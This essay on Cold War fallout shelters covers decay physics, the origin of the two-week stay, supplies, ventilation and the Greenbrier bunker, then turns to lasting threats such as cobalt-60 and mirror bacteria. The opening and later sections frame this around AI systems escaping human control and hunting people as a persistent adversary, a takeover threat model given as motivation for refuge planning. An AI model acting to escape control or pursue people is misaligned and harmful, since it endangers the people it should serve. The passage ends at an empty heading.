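# Fallout Shelters and Threats That Do Not Fade: How Long Could People Shelter from a Hostile AI?

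## Why did Cold War shelters plan for about two weeks?

A fallout shelter shields people from the radioactive dust of a nuclear explosion until they can safely leave. In the 1960s, American civil defence officials planned for stays of up to about two weeks because the dust loses most of its intensity on a schedule that physicists can predict. A refuge is meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe so that it can help humanity recover. One catastrophe that might call for a refuge is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Unlike fallout, which fades whatever the people in the shelter do, such systems could become a persistent adversary, an opponent that remains able to harm people who leave shelter and can search for them and adapt to what they do.

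### How fallout forms and fades

A nuclear explosion at or near the ground sucks soil into its rising cloud. The heat vaporises the weapon's radioactive products, which then condense onto the soil. The wind carries these particles, called fallout, until they settle. Greene (1965) compares fallout to sand in *Fallout Radiation Exposure Control*, a paper for the Office of Civil Defense. A seriously contaminated area would have between an ounce and a pound of it on every square foot, enough to see on a car or a window ledge. With a steady wind of 25 miles an hour, fallout would begin to arrive 100 miles away about four hours after the explosion. A burst high in the air lifts no soil and drops very little fallout nearby.

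The main danger from fallout is gamma rays, which pass through clothing and partly through ordinary walls. Particles on nearby ground and roofs emit these rays, so a person can receive a fatal dose without touching or inhaling the dust.

A radioactive isotope (a variety of an element with its own rate of decay) loses half its activity in a fixed time, called its half-life. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), puts the number of isotopes in fallout at more than 300. Their half-lives range from seconds or less to many years, and those with shorter half-lives emit more intensely but fade sooner. At any given moment, most of the radiation comes from isotopes whose half-lives are roughly the age of the fallout, because the shorter-lived ones have already decayed and the longer-lived ones are decaying slowly. The mixture therefore has no single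 half-life, and it fades more slowly as it ages.

A short calculation shows what shape the fading takes. Suppose that the number of isotopes with a lifetime near T falls off as T^-τ, and that the explosion makes equal amounts of each. An isotope with lifetime T emits at a rate proportional to (1/T) × e^(-t/T). Adding up over all lifetimes gives

∫ T^-τ × (1/T) × e^(-t/T) dT, which is proportional to t^-τ.

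The mixture's radioactivity falls as a power of time, with the same exponent that describes the spread of lifetimes. Corral, Font and Camacho (2011) measured that spread across some 3,000 radioactive nuclides in *Non-characteristic Half-lives in Radioactive Decay*. They found an exponent of about 1.19 for half-lives between a couple of minutes and about 300 years. They argue that the exponent should lie between 1 and 1.2 for nuclides that decay by emitting beta particles (fast electrons), as most fission products do, because half-life depends so steeply on the energy released. The paper does not discuss fallout, and a real explosion makes some isotopes in much larger amounts than others. Its result therefore explains why fallout should follow something close to a power law, but does not determine the exact exponent.

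Planners used 1.2:

R(t) = R1 × t^-1.2

Here t is the time since the explosion in hours, and R(t) is the dose rate, the radiation received per hour at a place, in roentgens per hour (R/hr). R1 is the dose rate the same fallout would give at one hour if all of it had landed by then. Since 7^1.2 is about 10, the formula implies that the dose rate falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, which is known as the seven-ten rule.

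For example, a place might have a rate of 1,000 R/hr at one hour. Integrating the formula gives the total dose between times ta and tb as 5 × R1 × (ta^-0.2 − tb^-0.2), where R1 is the rate at one hour.

| Time since explosion | Dose rate (R/hr) | Dose outdoors since hour one (R) | Dose still to come, by the formula (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 7 hours | 97 | 1,610 | 3,390 |
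| 24 hours | 22 | 2,350 | 2,650 |
| 49 hours | 9.4 | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| 7 days | 2.1 | 3,210 | 1,790 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 3,440 | 1,560 |

About 13 days after a nuclear explosion, the dose rate from fallout is a thousandth of what it was at one hour. The seven-ten rule, under which the rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, gives 343 hours, or just over two weeks. Waiting longer brings much less benefit, because the rate takes another 11 days to halve at two weeks, compared with 47 minutes at one hour.

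The last column matters most for understanding the plan. An unshielded person would receive about 3,400 R between the first hour and day 14. Glasstone and Dolan judge that about 700 rads over four days would kill the great majority of people (for gamma rays, rads and roentgens are close enough to compare directly). By the same formula, about 1,600 R would remain after day 14. This remainder falls very slowly, as t^-0.2, so it halves only when the time since the explosion has grown 32-fold. Two weeks marked the end of full-time sheltering, but the planners knew that the danger outside would continue well beyond that.

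### What planners did about the rest

A shelter's protection factor is how many times lower the dose rate is inside than on an imaginary smooth, open plain with the same fallout. According to Greene, the roughness of real ground gives people outdoors a factor of about 1.5, so someone who leaves a shelter rated at 100 is exposed to a dose rate about 67 times higher than inside, or less near buildings. House basements have factors of 10 to 20, according to *Radioactive Fallout* (Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson, 1986). The federal programme accepted spaces with factors of 40 and above, most of them in the inner cores of ordinary multistorey buildings. In the illustration, a factor of 40 reduces the dose over the first two weeks from 3,440 R to 86 R.

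To judge what dose people could bear after that, Greene used a method from a 1962 handbook by the National Committee on Radiation Protection and Measurements. It assumes that a tenth of any radiation injury is permanent and that the body repairs the rest at 2.5% a day. The unrepaired injury is called the equivalent residual dose, and most people can look after themselves while theirs stays below about 200 R. The measure covers sickness and death within weeks or months, but not cancers that appear years later.

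Because the body repairs some radiation damage, leaving the shelter is much less dangerous than the total dose suggests. If someone in the 1,000 R/hr area leaves after two weeks and lives in the open from then on, they take in about 370 R over the next 40 days on the ideal plain, but the unrepaired part peaks at roughly 220 R. On real ground, which reduces the dose by a factor of 1.5, the peak is nearer 150 R, which is below the threshold for sickness if the shelter was good. So at this level of fallout, a person could leave at two weeks and, with luck, never feel ill, even though their calculated future dose was more than a thousand roentgens.

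Heavier fallout required active measures, and the simplest was to keep using the shelter part of the time. Greene gives the example of a place with 14,300 R/hr at one hour and a shelter with a protection factor of 1,000. To stay below the sickness line there, people must cut their average exposure after the second week to one-fourteenth of what it would be on the open plain. Without cleanup, they can spend about two and a half hours a day outside. To work an eight-hour shift, they must first reduce the radiation at the workplace by a factor of about 4.6 and spend the other 16 hours under cover.

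Such a reduction was achievable because decontamination means moving dust, which street sweepers, hoses and road graders can do. On a smooth plain, half of the dose rate at any point comes from fallout within 50 feet, and on real ground from within perhaps 25, so clearing a small circle halves the rate at its centre. Clearing a car park might lower the rate there twentyfold, but in a nearby part of the building next door by a factor of only about 1.5. Greene notes that crews could not safely work outside in the first days, when shelters save lives, so the benefit of decontamination is that places can be used again sooner. A tenfold reduction in the radiation at a factory lets it reopen 7 to 20 times sooner, and the lower figure follows from the seven-ten rule.

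The remaining option was to leave for somewhere cleaner. In the first hours this would usually have been a mistake, because people would travel through the worst of the radiation without knowing where the clean areas were. Greene expected most such moves to happen days or weeks after the attack. People who had to go on foot should bunch together, because their bodies shield one another. The average dose in a tight group of 60 would be about a third of what it would be if they walked separately.

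His general conclusion is that if a shelter has kept its occupants from falling ill for two weeks, there is no basic reason why they should fall ill from the radiation they meet afterwards. This holds only if they reached the shelter in time, the fallout comes from weapons that exploded within a few hours of one another, and they continue to manage their exposure. The conclusion applies to a hazard that weakens steadily while the body recovers, so that by the end of the second week, people who use the shelter part of the time can repair injury faster than they accumulate it.

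### Where the figure came from

The length of a shelter stay became a concern only once planners had to consider fallout. Early post-war planners in the United States thought of shelters mainly as protection against blast and the radiation of the explosion itself, which pass quickly. On 1 March 1954 the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated more than 7,000 square miles, showing that people hundreds of miles from any target might need cover. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) describes the policy changes that followed. The civil defence administrator, Val Peterson, kept for some time to plans for evacuating cities, although fallout had made evacuation much less attractive. In December 1956 his agency proposed shelters against both blast and fallout. In May 1958 his successor, Leo Hoegh, announced a policy of fallout shelters only,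 which private owners would build, and a national shelter plan followed that December. Three years later the Kennedy administration took responsibility for finding, marking and stocking public shelters in existing buildings.

The committee's chapter on this history mentions no length of stay, and it remains uncertain when the two-week figure first appeared officially, but it was in print by November 1963. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Fallout Shelter Program* (1963) stated that radiation falls to roughly 10% in seven hours and 1% in two days, but that in some areas it could require people to stay in shelter for as long as two weeks. The accompanying maps assumed an attack of more than 5,000 megatons, with about 65% of it exploding at ground level. People in the worst band, shown darkest on the maps, would need one to two weeks of shelter, those in the next band two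 days to a week, and those in the lightest band only the first day or two.

The programme then applied the upper figure of two weeks everywhere, which made sense because nobody could know in advance which way the wind would blow. Greene, writing in 1965, used two weeks in his own calculations because the government stocked shelters for nominally that long. He notes that the dose rate will have dropped about a thousandfold by then, but he does not derive the two weeks from it. The government seems to have chosen the figure partly because radiation would have fallen enough by then nearly everywhere, and partly for administrative convenience, since it was a round period for which the government could afford to buy biscuits and water.

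### Where the rule stops working

The formula describes undisturbed fallout from a single explosion. While fallout is still landing, the dose rate at a place can rise even though every particle is decaying. In a large war, later explosions would add fresh fallout to the old. If an explosion ten days after the first left an equal deposit in the illustrative area, the dose rate on day 14 would be about 5 R/hr instead of 0.9, and the people sheltering there would have to restart their wait. Shapiro and colleagues explain that fallout from many weapons overlaps in ways that are hard to predict. They report a calculation for an attack on about 1,000 American population centres, in which areas receiving at least 500 rads in a week covered about a fifth of the country and nearly all of the northeast. The total area was three times what they would get by adding up the separate fallout patterns.

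Even for one explosion, the exponent is an average. Glasstone and Dolan say the seven-ten rule is accurate to within about 25% for the first two weeks and within a factor of two up to roughly six months, but they also report weapons tests with measured exponents from 0.9 to 2.0. If the exponent stayed at 0.9 throughout, the rate at two weeks in the illustration would be 5.3 R/hr. If it stayed at 2.0, the rate would be 0.009 R/hr. People in a shelter could not safely rely on the number of days alone, which is why the stocks included radiation meters.

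Weather mostly reduces radiation from fallout. Rain washes particles into the soil, and on parts of the Marshall Islands the dose rate 25 days after the Bravo test was about 40% of the expected value. In a dry temperate region, the effect during the first month would probably be small. But wind and runoff can raise radiation locally by sweeping particles against kerbs and walls.

After about six months the dose rate falls considerably faster than the formula predicts, so the 1,600 R in the illustration is too high. The percentages that Glasstone and Dolan tabulate from the full decay curve imply about 800 R. The radioactivity that persists after that comes mainly from caesium-137 and strontium-90, which each have a half-life of about 30 years. They are hazardous mainly because they enter food, and strontium collects in bone. Neither isotope decays much in two weeks or even two years, so they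 remained a problem for farming and food inspection after people had left the shelters.

### Was two weeks too short?

There is a good case that two weeks was too short for the worst-hit places. Glasstone and Dolan calculate the dose that an unprotected person living outdoors would have received after the Bravo test at the uninhabited northwestern tip of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles from the explosion. That person would have received 3,300 rads in the first 96 hours, another 530 by the end of the first week, 1,080 over the rest of the month and 1,100 over the rest of the year. By the decay rule, about half of the 1,080 rads would have come after day 14. Someone who had sheltered perfectly for two weeks and then lived outdoors would therefore have received roughly 1,600 rads over the rest of the year, about a third of it before the end of the month. Even allowing for rain and the body's repair,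 that person would probably have become seriously ill.

Anyone who took two weeks as an all-clear was therefore badly misinformed about such a place, but a longer full-time stay was not obviously the remedy. The Rongelap figures correspond to a rate of a little over 2,000 R/hr one hour after detonation. At 2,200 R/hr, according to Greene's chart, people leaving good shelters would need to cut their later exposure by about half. By his arithmetic, that allows about 18 hours a day outside, so sleeping in the shelter would have been nearly enough. Heavier fallout would have required more time inside. At 57,200 R/hr, the highest level in the chart, people in a shelter with a protection factor of 1,000 could go out for less than half an hour a day at the end of the second week, so they would still have needed to shelter almost full-time. Greene expected such levels only in small areas, even after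 a heavy attack, and the people there would have needed to move away.

A longer stay would also have done little for people in poor shelters. In the illustration, 79% of the two-week dose arrives by hour 49. People who developed radiation sickness would have absorbed most of the dose that caused it in the first few days, so thicker walls or reaching the basement sooner would have helped them far more than a third week inside.

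The criticism applies most strongly to the supplies. A building keeps its protection factor after two weeks, and Greene relies on people returning to it at night, but he concedes that by then they might lack the food or water to stay. In the most radioactive areas, the plan depended on people finding both during short trips outside, soon after an attack of thousands of megatons.

### Advice for a single explosion today

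Current American guidance for a single nuclear detonation starts with a much shorter stay. The Federal Emergency Management Agency tells people to get inside the nearest solid building, stay there for 24 hours unless local authorities say otherwise, and listen for further instructions. A basement or the middle of a large building is best.

The physics has not changed since 1963. Between the first hour and the twenty-fourth, the dose rate falls about 45-fold, and an unshielded person would receive roughly two thirds of the two-week dose on that first day. In the illustrative area, an ordinary basement with a protection factor of 10 would cut a certainly fatal first-day dose of 2,350 R to 235 R, which gives a fair chance of survival. On its maps, the Defense Department had called for no more than a day or two of shelter across the lightest band.

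A single explosion differs from a large attack because the places around the fallout area still function. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that a one-megaton weapon exploding on the ground, with all its energy from fission, would give an unsheltered person 450 rads or more within two days over about 1,300 square kilometres. That is a square about 36 kilometres on a side, with working hospitals, fuel and undamaged towns beyond it. Evacuation, which Greene had to leave for the days or weeks after an attack, can then become the main plan from the second day. In the first 24 hours, officials can measure where the fallout has gone and choose the roads out, and people in the few places that are still too radioactive can stay put until someone comes for them. The planners of 1963 had to assume an attack that could put dangerous or lethal fallout on about 75% of the country's land. A shelter manager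 in the middle of it could not count on a clean county within reach or on anyone coming to help.

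## What did a two-week shelter hold, and how long could the best bunkers last?

The US government spent $2.42 per person on supplies for its public fallout shelters. In November 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense broke the sum down as follows:

| Item | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| Wheat biscuits and a carbohydrate supplement, 10,000 calories in all | $1.17 |
| Steel water drums and liners, which become toilets when empty | $0.44 |
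| Medical kit | $0.25 |
| Radiation meters | $0.18 |
| Sanitation kit | $0.17 |
| Warehousing and transport | $0.21 |

Each person also had 14 quarts of water, which cost the federal government nothing because local authorities filled the drums. The supplies for 50 million people took up as much room as 50,000 railway boxcars. By that November, shelters with room for 26 million people had received some or all of their supplies, although the federal survey had found space for 104 million.

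### Food and water

Over two weeks, 10,000 calories comes to about 700 a day. The Office of Civil Defense's *Shelter Management Textbook* (1967), used to train shelter managers, recommended dividing each day's ration into five or six servings of a few crackers each. An inactive adult burns roughly 2,000 calories a day, so someone on this ration would lose about five pounds of body fat in two weeks, which most people can stand. The textbook says healthy people could get through the stay with no food at all. It still favored stocking biscuits because people would have to work when they came out, the old and the sick might not cope with fasting, and a manager who could not feed people would soon lose their cooperation. On the same daily ration for two months, the loss would be more than 20 pounds.

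The water ration left much less room for error. A 17.5-gallon drum held two weeks' supply for five people, at one quart each a day. The Office of Civil Defense thought people could survive on a quart, but only if the shelter stayed close to 70°F and nobody did hard physical work, ate salty food or had diarrhoea or burns. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Fallout Shelters in Terminal Buildings* (1969), a design guide for airports, set a higher minimum for drinking of two quarts a day, with three preferred.

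The same guide told airports to plan for up to four weeks inside, because an attack might last two weeks and people might need shelter for another two weeks after the last explosion. Over four weeks, the federal stock would have given each person half a quart of water a day. Four or five days without water would kill a large part of a shelter's population, so thirst would have driven people outside long before hunger did. To delay this, managers were supposed to drain the building's pipes, tanks and toilet cisterns and melt any ice in its refrigerators. According to the textbook, some managers would still have to send people out for water before it was completely safe.

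The sanitation and medical kits were just as basic. A sanitation kit for 50 people contained ten rolls of toilet paper and a plastic seat that fitted on a drum. The medical kits held aspirin, penicillin tablets, a sedative, bandages and treatments for toothache and diarrhoea, which was enough for minor complaints. They had no insulin, so a diabetic who ran out would have depended on other diabetics in the shelter to share theirs.

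### Air and heat

Ventilating a shelter could cost far more than stocking it. The Department of Defense estimated that ventilating basements could make them usable for another 31 million people at about $12 a person, five times what it spent per person on food, drums, kits and meters.

Crowding was the problem, because the Federal Aviation Administration's guide allowed as little as ten square feet of floor per person, or 80 cubic feet of air under an eight-foot ceiling. By its figures, a person uses about one cubic foot of oxygen an hour and breathes out 0.82 cubic feet of carbon dioxide. If such a room were completely sealed, carbon dioxide would reach 2%, the most the guide recommends, after about two hours, and 4%, the most it considers survivable for long, after about four. Oxygen would take about seven hours to fall from 21% to 12%, the lowest level the guide says will sustain life.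 Carbon dioxide would therefore harm people while they still had enough oxygen. They would breathe faster and deeper, then feel sick and lose coordination, and above about 10% carbon dioxide they would pass out.

The usual official minimum was three cubic feet of fresh air per person per minute. In the illustration, that keeps carbon dioxide at about 0.5%, which is comfortably safe, but it removes little of the heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, and this airflow, if it warms by 18°F on its way through the shelter, carries away only about 17 watts. The rest has to leave through the walls or as moisture in the outgoing air, and neither works well on a hot, humid day. The earth around an underground shelter may keep it cool for the first day or two, according to the Office of Civil Defense, but after that the temperature climbs quickly.

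Engineers expressed the limit as an "effective temperature" of 85°F, a measure that combines heat, humidity and air movement. In still air, a room reaches this limit at 100°F if the humidity is about a third, but at only 85°F if the air is saturated, as it may well be in a room full of sweating people. Above the limit, heat can disable people and eventually kill them. People also need to drink more in the heat, so a water ration that was adequate only in a cool room would be too small. According to the textbook, three cubic feet of air a minute would not be enough in warm weather unless the shelter had another form of cooling.

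Most public shelters had no fans and relied on air drifting through doors, windows and cracks. Some had ventilation kits that people worked with pedals. General American Research Division's *Ventilation Kits*, a report for the Office of Civil Defense, recommended foot power for future designs because arms are an inefficient way to drive a machine. KI4U, a website on nuclear survival, reproduces instructions for a simple homemade pump that moves air with plastic flaps. Researchers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, ran a six-foot version for 1,000 hours at 4,000 cubic feet a minute and found only minor tears in the flaps. At the official minimum per person, that is enough air for about 1,300 people for six weeks.

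Apart from ventilation, a basic shelter needed very little power. People can eat, use the toilet and clean up with one to five footcandles of light, and a well-lit shopping street of the time had about 2.5. A pedal generator could supply dim light almost indefinitely. As a last resort, the textbook suggests using the charger for the radiation meters as a lamp.

### Why shelters could use outside air

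All this assumes that the outside air is safe to breathe, which was reasonable for fallout. The federal programme supplied no filters because the Department of Defense did not expect harmful amounts of fallout dust to get indoors, and filters do not stop gamma rays.

The Federal Aviation Administration was a little more cautious, since some fallout particles are only three microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across. It considered a good commercial filter adequate for most shelters, but thought control rooms justified something better because staff there had to stay well enough to work. It advised pointing the air intake downwards so that less dust would fall in, and it wanted shielding between the filter and the occupants because radioactive dust would build up in the filter.

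Fire was the main reason to close the vents. A one-megaton explosion might start fires over 250 square miles, and air drawn in near the fires could be hundreds of degrees hot and full of carbon monoxide. At a concentration of 1%, carbon monoxide kills in one to three minutes. For shelters at risk, the guide describes supplying oxygen from high-pressure cylinders or from sodium chlorate candles like those the US Navy burned in submarines. Two candles would supply 100 people for about two hours, but they would also add a good deal of heat.

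Removing carbon dioxide took a lot of material. The guide calls for 8 pounds of soda lime (a chemical absorbent) per person per day, or 10.5 pounds of an alternative called baralyme. A hundred people would therefore use at least 800 pounds a day, or more than five tons in two weeks. The absorbents also had to be replaced every four to seven years, even if unused. The guide treats sealed operation as a temporary measure while fires burned nearby, and tells airports to check whether large fires were likely before buying any of the equipment.

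### How long could the Greenbrier last?

Government bunkers had far larger stocks. One of the best documented, finished in the early 1960s, is the shelter for the US Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. It had a 25-ton blast door and more than 112,000 square feet of floor space, and could house up to 1,100 people. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* (about 2000) reports that it held enough food for up to 60 days. The Nuclear Museum also gives 60 days, for 1,000 people, but KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011), a radio station's account that draws on the hotel's historian, puts the food supply at six months.

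The water tanks fit the 60-day figure better than the six-month one. West Virginia Tourism, the state's tourist office, lists three tanks of 25,000 gallons each, or about 68 gallons for each of 1,100 people. Over 60 days that is a little over a gallon a day, enough for drinking and a quick wash. Over six months it is about a quart and a half a day, less than the aviation guide's minimum for drinking alone. The comparison is not conclusive, because the bunker had purification equipment and might have been able to refill its tanks. The six months of food could also have been meant for a smaller group.

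The bunker also had three 14,000-gallon diesel tanks. Over 60 days, they would supply 700 gallons a day, enough for ordinary generators to produce roughly 400 kilowatts around the clock. That is about a third of a kilowatt per person, which is plausible for a bunker with lighting, kitchens, pumps, cooling and a television studio. If the fuel had to last six months, average power would drop to about a third of that, and the occupants would have had to switch off a lot of equipment. Only the food supply has a published duration. Whether water or fuel would have run out before the food depends on how people used them.

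Air was a much tighter limit. Coffee or Die, a magazine about military life, reports that the bunker could run on its own air for 72 hours and then had to draw in filtered outside air. The magazine is a weak source for such an exact number, but the bunker's size makes it plausible. If the ceilings averaged ten feet, 1,100 people would have had about 1,000 cubic feet of air each, and with the vents shut, carbon dioxide would have reached 4% in about 50 hours. A moderate supply of absorbent could have extended that to three days. Staying sealed for the full 60 days would have required about 264 tons of soda lime. The Greenbrier could last two months only if its air intake kept working.

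Nobody tested the 60-day figure either. In winter, when the hotel was quiet, the managers sealed about 150 people inside to test the equipment, but only for 12 to 16 hours at a time. A longer exercise would have disrupted the hotel and raised suspicion. In the research behind the public shelters, groups lived in confinement for longer, up to two weeks.

Commonly quoted figures for other government bunkers are of the same order. They range from 30 days for about 500 people in Canada's Diefenbunker, near Ottawa, to three months for about 4,000 in Britain's emergency government headquarters at Corsham, in Wiltshire.

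Switzerland extended strong shelter construction to private buildings under a 1963 law. TACDA's *Construction of Private Air Raid Shelters* (2024), an American civil defence association's republication of Swiss technical directives, covers blast doors, air locks, decontamination rooms and escape tunnels. These go well beyond what an American office basement offered. But the directives also cover natural and fresh-air ventilation, so a blast-resistant Swiss shelter could still depend on outside air.

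### What planners expected from outside

The public shelters depended on the surface for much more than air. Federal stocks included no lamps, generators, bedding, tools or radios. The Office of Civil Defense said it left out lamps because it expected many shelters to keep their normal electricity. Shelter managers could borrow transistor radios from the people inside to get news. They were supposed to stay in touch with a local control centre by telephone, or by runner if the lines failed, and the centre would normally tell them when to let people out.

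Managers could leave many problems until the first short trips outdoors, a period the textbook calls "temporary emergence" and treats as a normal stage of the stay. If someone died, the staff would wrap the body, move it out of sight and wait until radiation had fallen enough for them to bury it under three feet of earth. They could deal with rubbish and toilet waste at the same time. Volunteers would look for water, medicines, batteries and more varied food, contact officials, and take the seriously ill to any hospital that was still open. Some shelters would then become dormitories, where people slept and ate while they repaired the town.

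The short stay also influenced the design of the buildings. Ten square feet per person was tolerable partly because people could spread into roomier, less shielded parts of the building after a few days, as the radiation outside weakened. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore advised designers not to pay for thick walls everywhere. In shelters that had filters, two weeks of dust should not block the airflow too badly if the filters were clean at the start, according to the textbook.

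The Greenbrier bunker was better equipped to stay sealed. It had its own power plant, a dispensary with prescription drugs and an incinerator that could serve as a crematorium. But a small staff had to renew the food, medicines and filters for 30 years, and lorries delivered supplies at night. The air came in through a small concrete building on the hotel grounds. The managers put a high-voltage warning on its door and told anyone who asked that it held a transformer.

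## What changes when a danger has no known end date?

Two weeks of biscuits or two months of diesel is enough only if the danger outside fades before the supplies run out. Fallout usually fades in time, since its dose rate drops a thousandfold in about 13 days. Radioactive cobalt would take decades. Bacteria that could live and multiply outdoors might never go away. A persistent adversary could also remain, and unlike bacteria, it could search for people in shelters.

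### Cobalt-60 would fade over decades

Soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed it on American radio in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, pointed out that the bomb's neutrons could make another element radioactive. If that element stayed radioactive for about five years, it would have time to spread through the air and settle as dust over the whole earth. Szilard calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release enough neutrons to kill everyone this way. He did not name the element in the broadcast, but *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) credits him with the idea of the cobalt bomb. Ordinary cobalt in the bomb's casing would absorb neutrons and become cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years.

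Cobalt-60 is a single isotope, so its radioactivity halves at a fixed interval. It takes about ten half-lives, or 52 years, to fall a thousandfold. After two weeks it would have fallen only 0.5%, and after ten years 27% would remain.

If one place were contaminated with ordinary fallout and another with cobalt-60, both might read 0.9 R/hr two weeks after an explosion, the level to which ordinary fallout decays from 1,000 R/hr in that time. By the decay formula, the fallout would deliver about 1,560 R more. The cobalt-60 would deliver about 7,400 R in the next year alone, and 60,000 R in all. By Greene's method of judging injury, someone who left a good shelter on day 14 and lived outdoors on real ground would stay below the sickness line of 200 R in the fallout, but would cross it after about 17 days in the cobalt. The body would repair injury no faster there, and the dose rate would fall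 by only 0.04% a day.

The other measures in the fallout plan would also work less well. Hoses and street sweepers can move cobalt dust, but Szilard's dust would keep settling for years, so crews would have to clean the same ground repeatedly. Nobody could move to a cleaner area if the dust covered the whole earth. Earlier in the broadcast, Szilard had estimated that dispersing American cities to protect them from blast would mean moving 30 to 60 million people, but he thought dispersal would not help at all against radioactivity.

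Beckstead reports that one American company advertised private shelters for stays of six months to five years. After five years, fallout from a cobalt bomb would still be about half as radioactive as it was at the start. But a builder who knew the starting dose rate could calculate when it would become tolerable, and therefore how long the refuge had to last. Beckstead counts a cobalt bomb among the very few catastrophes that might leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors.

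### Mirror bacteria might never fade

Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but all known life uses the same set. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe hypothetical "mirror bacteria" built from the opposite set. Nobody has made these bacteria, but Cooper and Sweere think somebody plausibly could within the next few decades. Viruses, predators and immune systems mostly recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria could escape nearly all of them. They would probably grow slowly, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, but their population could still increase because few natural enemies would be killing them.

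Cooper and Sweere expect that mirror bacteria would be essentially impossible to remove from an environment they had entered. Antimicrobials could protect small areas, but only if people kept applying them. Engineered predators might clear an enclosed space, but in the open they would starve as their prey became scarce, before eating all of it. Some of this remains guesswork. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts at a UK government meeting in January 2025 thought nobody would understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed.

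*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, sketches how the whole US population might shelter from such an organism. It proposes "safe zones" with filtered air, where fans keep the pressure higher than outside so that air leaks out rather than in. People would need these for at least a year. The bacteria would still be there afterwards, but the report assumes that drugs could be available by then if enough essential workers survive.

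The danger would grow during the wait, whereas fallout is at its worst near the start. Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air averages 10,000 of the bacteria per cubic metre over the first year and reaches a million by its end. They also assume that a person breathes one cubic metre an hour and that a single bacterium can infect. To keep the average worker's intake below one bacterium over the year's 8,760 hours, shelters and respirators together would have to cut exposure by a factor of about 100 million. If the drugs took a second year, the factor for that year would be about ten billion by the same arithmetic. The assumptions are deliberately severe, and a milder organism would require much less protection.

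Working outside would be very hard. *The four pillars*, a biodefence proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a hazmat suit with its own air supply cuts exposure by a factor of about a million. On the RAND figures, a worker in such a suit would inhale one bacterium, on average, after 100 hours outside in the first year, and after one hour once the bacteria reached their final level. People would still have to deliver food, run the power stations and develop the drugs. According to the proposal, Swiss and Finnish shelters could protect millions of people while their food lasts (Beckstead puts Swiss stocks at four and a half months), but staying inside is "not a viable long-term strategy".

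A shelter against mirror bacteria also has to work without interruption, whereas people in a fallout shelter whose fan broke on day 20 could usually open the doors. In *Last line of defense*, a LessWrong discussion of one design, a critic points out that if a battery failed and the pressure dropped, bacteria could enter through tiny holes and kill everyone. The designer proposes backup power, manual overrides and simple parts that the occupants can repair. The critic asks whether the backups would last for years or decades, since the occupants would need a very large stock of spares if industry had stopped.

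### An adversary could search

Mirror bacteria could evolve, and Cooper and Sweere expect natural selection to favour those that can use more kinds of food. But the bacteria would reach a shelter only by drifting or being carried there, however many people were inside. An adversary could search for the shelter because people were inside, and try another method if the first failed.

*The four pillars* makes a similar distinction for biological weapons. It argues that preparing a drug for each pathogen on a list of likely ones is a good way to deal with natural outbreaks, but would fail against a determined adversary, who could choose a pathogen that isn't on the list. It prefers masks and filters, because any pathogen has to enter a body to do harm. People in a shelter have no equivalent defence against every kind of attack, since an adversary could block the air intake instead of contaminating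 the air.

A hostile search would also make conditions outside much harder to judge. People can use meter readings to estimate future radiation levels, but a quiet month might mean that the adversary has gone or only that it is searching elsewhere. The danger would also depend on what the occupants did, because each of the short trips outside that Cold War shelter managers counted on could reveal the shelter to a nearby adversary.

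### What Cold War planners knew about a long war

American planners did consider an enemy who would keep attacking. In the 1950 broadcast, Szilard imagined a ten-year war with the Soviet Union, and the 1969 guide for airport shelters allowed for a two-week attack. By 1980 the idea had reached the most senior officials in government.

The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes the plans that President Carter approved in July 1980. His advisers wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war in stages. Under an approach they called "look-shoot-look", American forces would use reconnaissance to find a target, strike it and then check the result. William Odom, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, expected that leaders would not want to waste scarce weapons and that "days and weeks will pass as we try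 to locate worthy targets". The directive called for reserve forces for the later stages and allowed commanders to hold back attacks on the Soviet political system and industry until then. An enemy with the same plan could have missed a bunker on the first day and struck it in the third week.

Carter had dealt with the American side of this problem a few weeks earlier. *Presidential Directive NSC–58* (Office of the Historian, 1980) ordered officials to build a system that would keep the presidency working through a nuclear war, even if the enemy kept attacking for a long time. The Office of the Historian links the two directives to a worrying crisis exercise in 1978, false alarms of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

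The directive relied on having several possible presidents in different places, rather than on a deeper bunker or larger food stores. It called for support for at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. Officials also needed ways to locate these people, communicate with them and confirm who they were, so that the country would know who was legally in charge. A directive of November 1979 had already called for communications that could endure a prolonged conflict. Before that, communications had needed to last only long enough to transmit the order to retaliate.

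Some officials also feared that the Soviet Union would be in charge afterwards. A Pentagon targeting review in 1978 reported that Soviet leaders planned to win a nuclear war, meaning that they would have forces that could dominate the post-war world. According to the National Security Archive, research since the Cold War suggests that this was exaggerated and that Soviet leaders had little confidence that their country could even survive. In Western Europe, where an invasion was easier to imagine, several governments prepared secret "stay-behind" networks with hidden weapons and radios. Italy's prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, publicly confirmed his country's network in 1990.

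None of this changed the two-week figure for public shelters, which did not account for a second round of strikes, an enemy still hunting for targets, or hostile troops outside the shelter. Planners could calculate when the fallout would fade but not when an enemy would stop. The 1980 directive provided dispersal and good communications for the president's successors, but most of the public had neither.

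### A simple model of waiting

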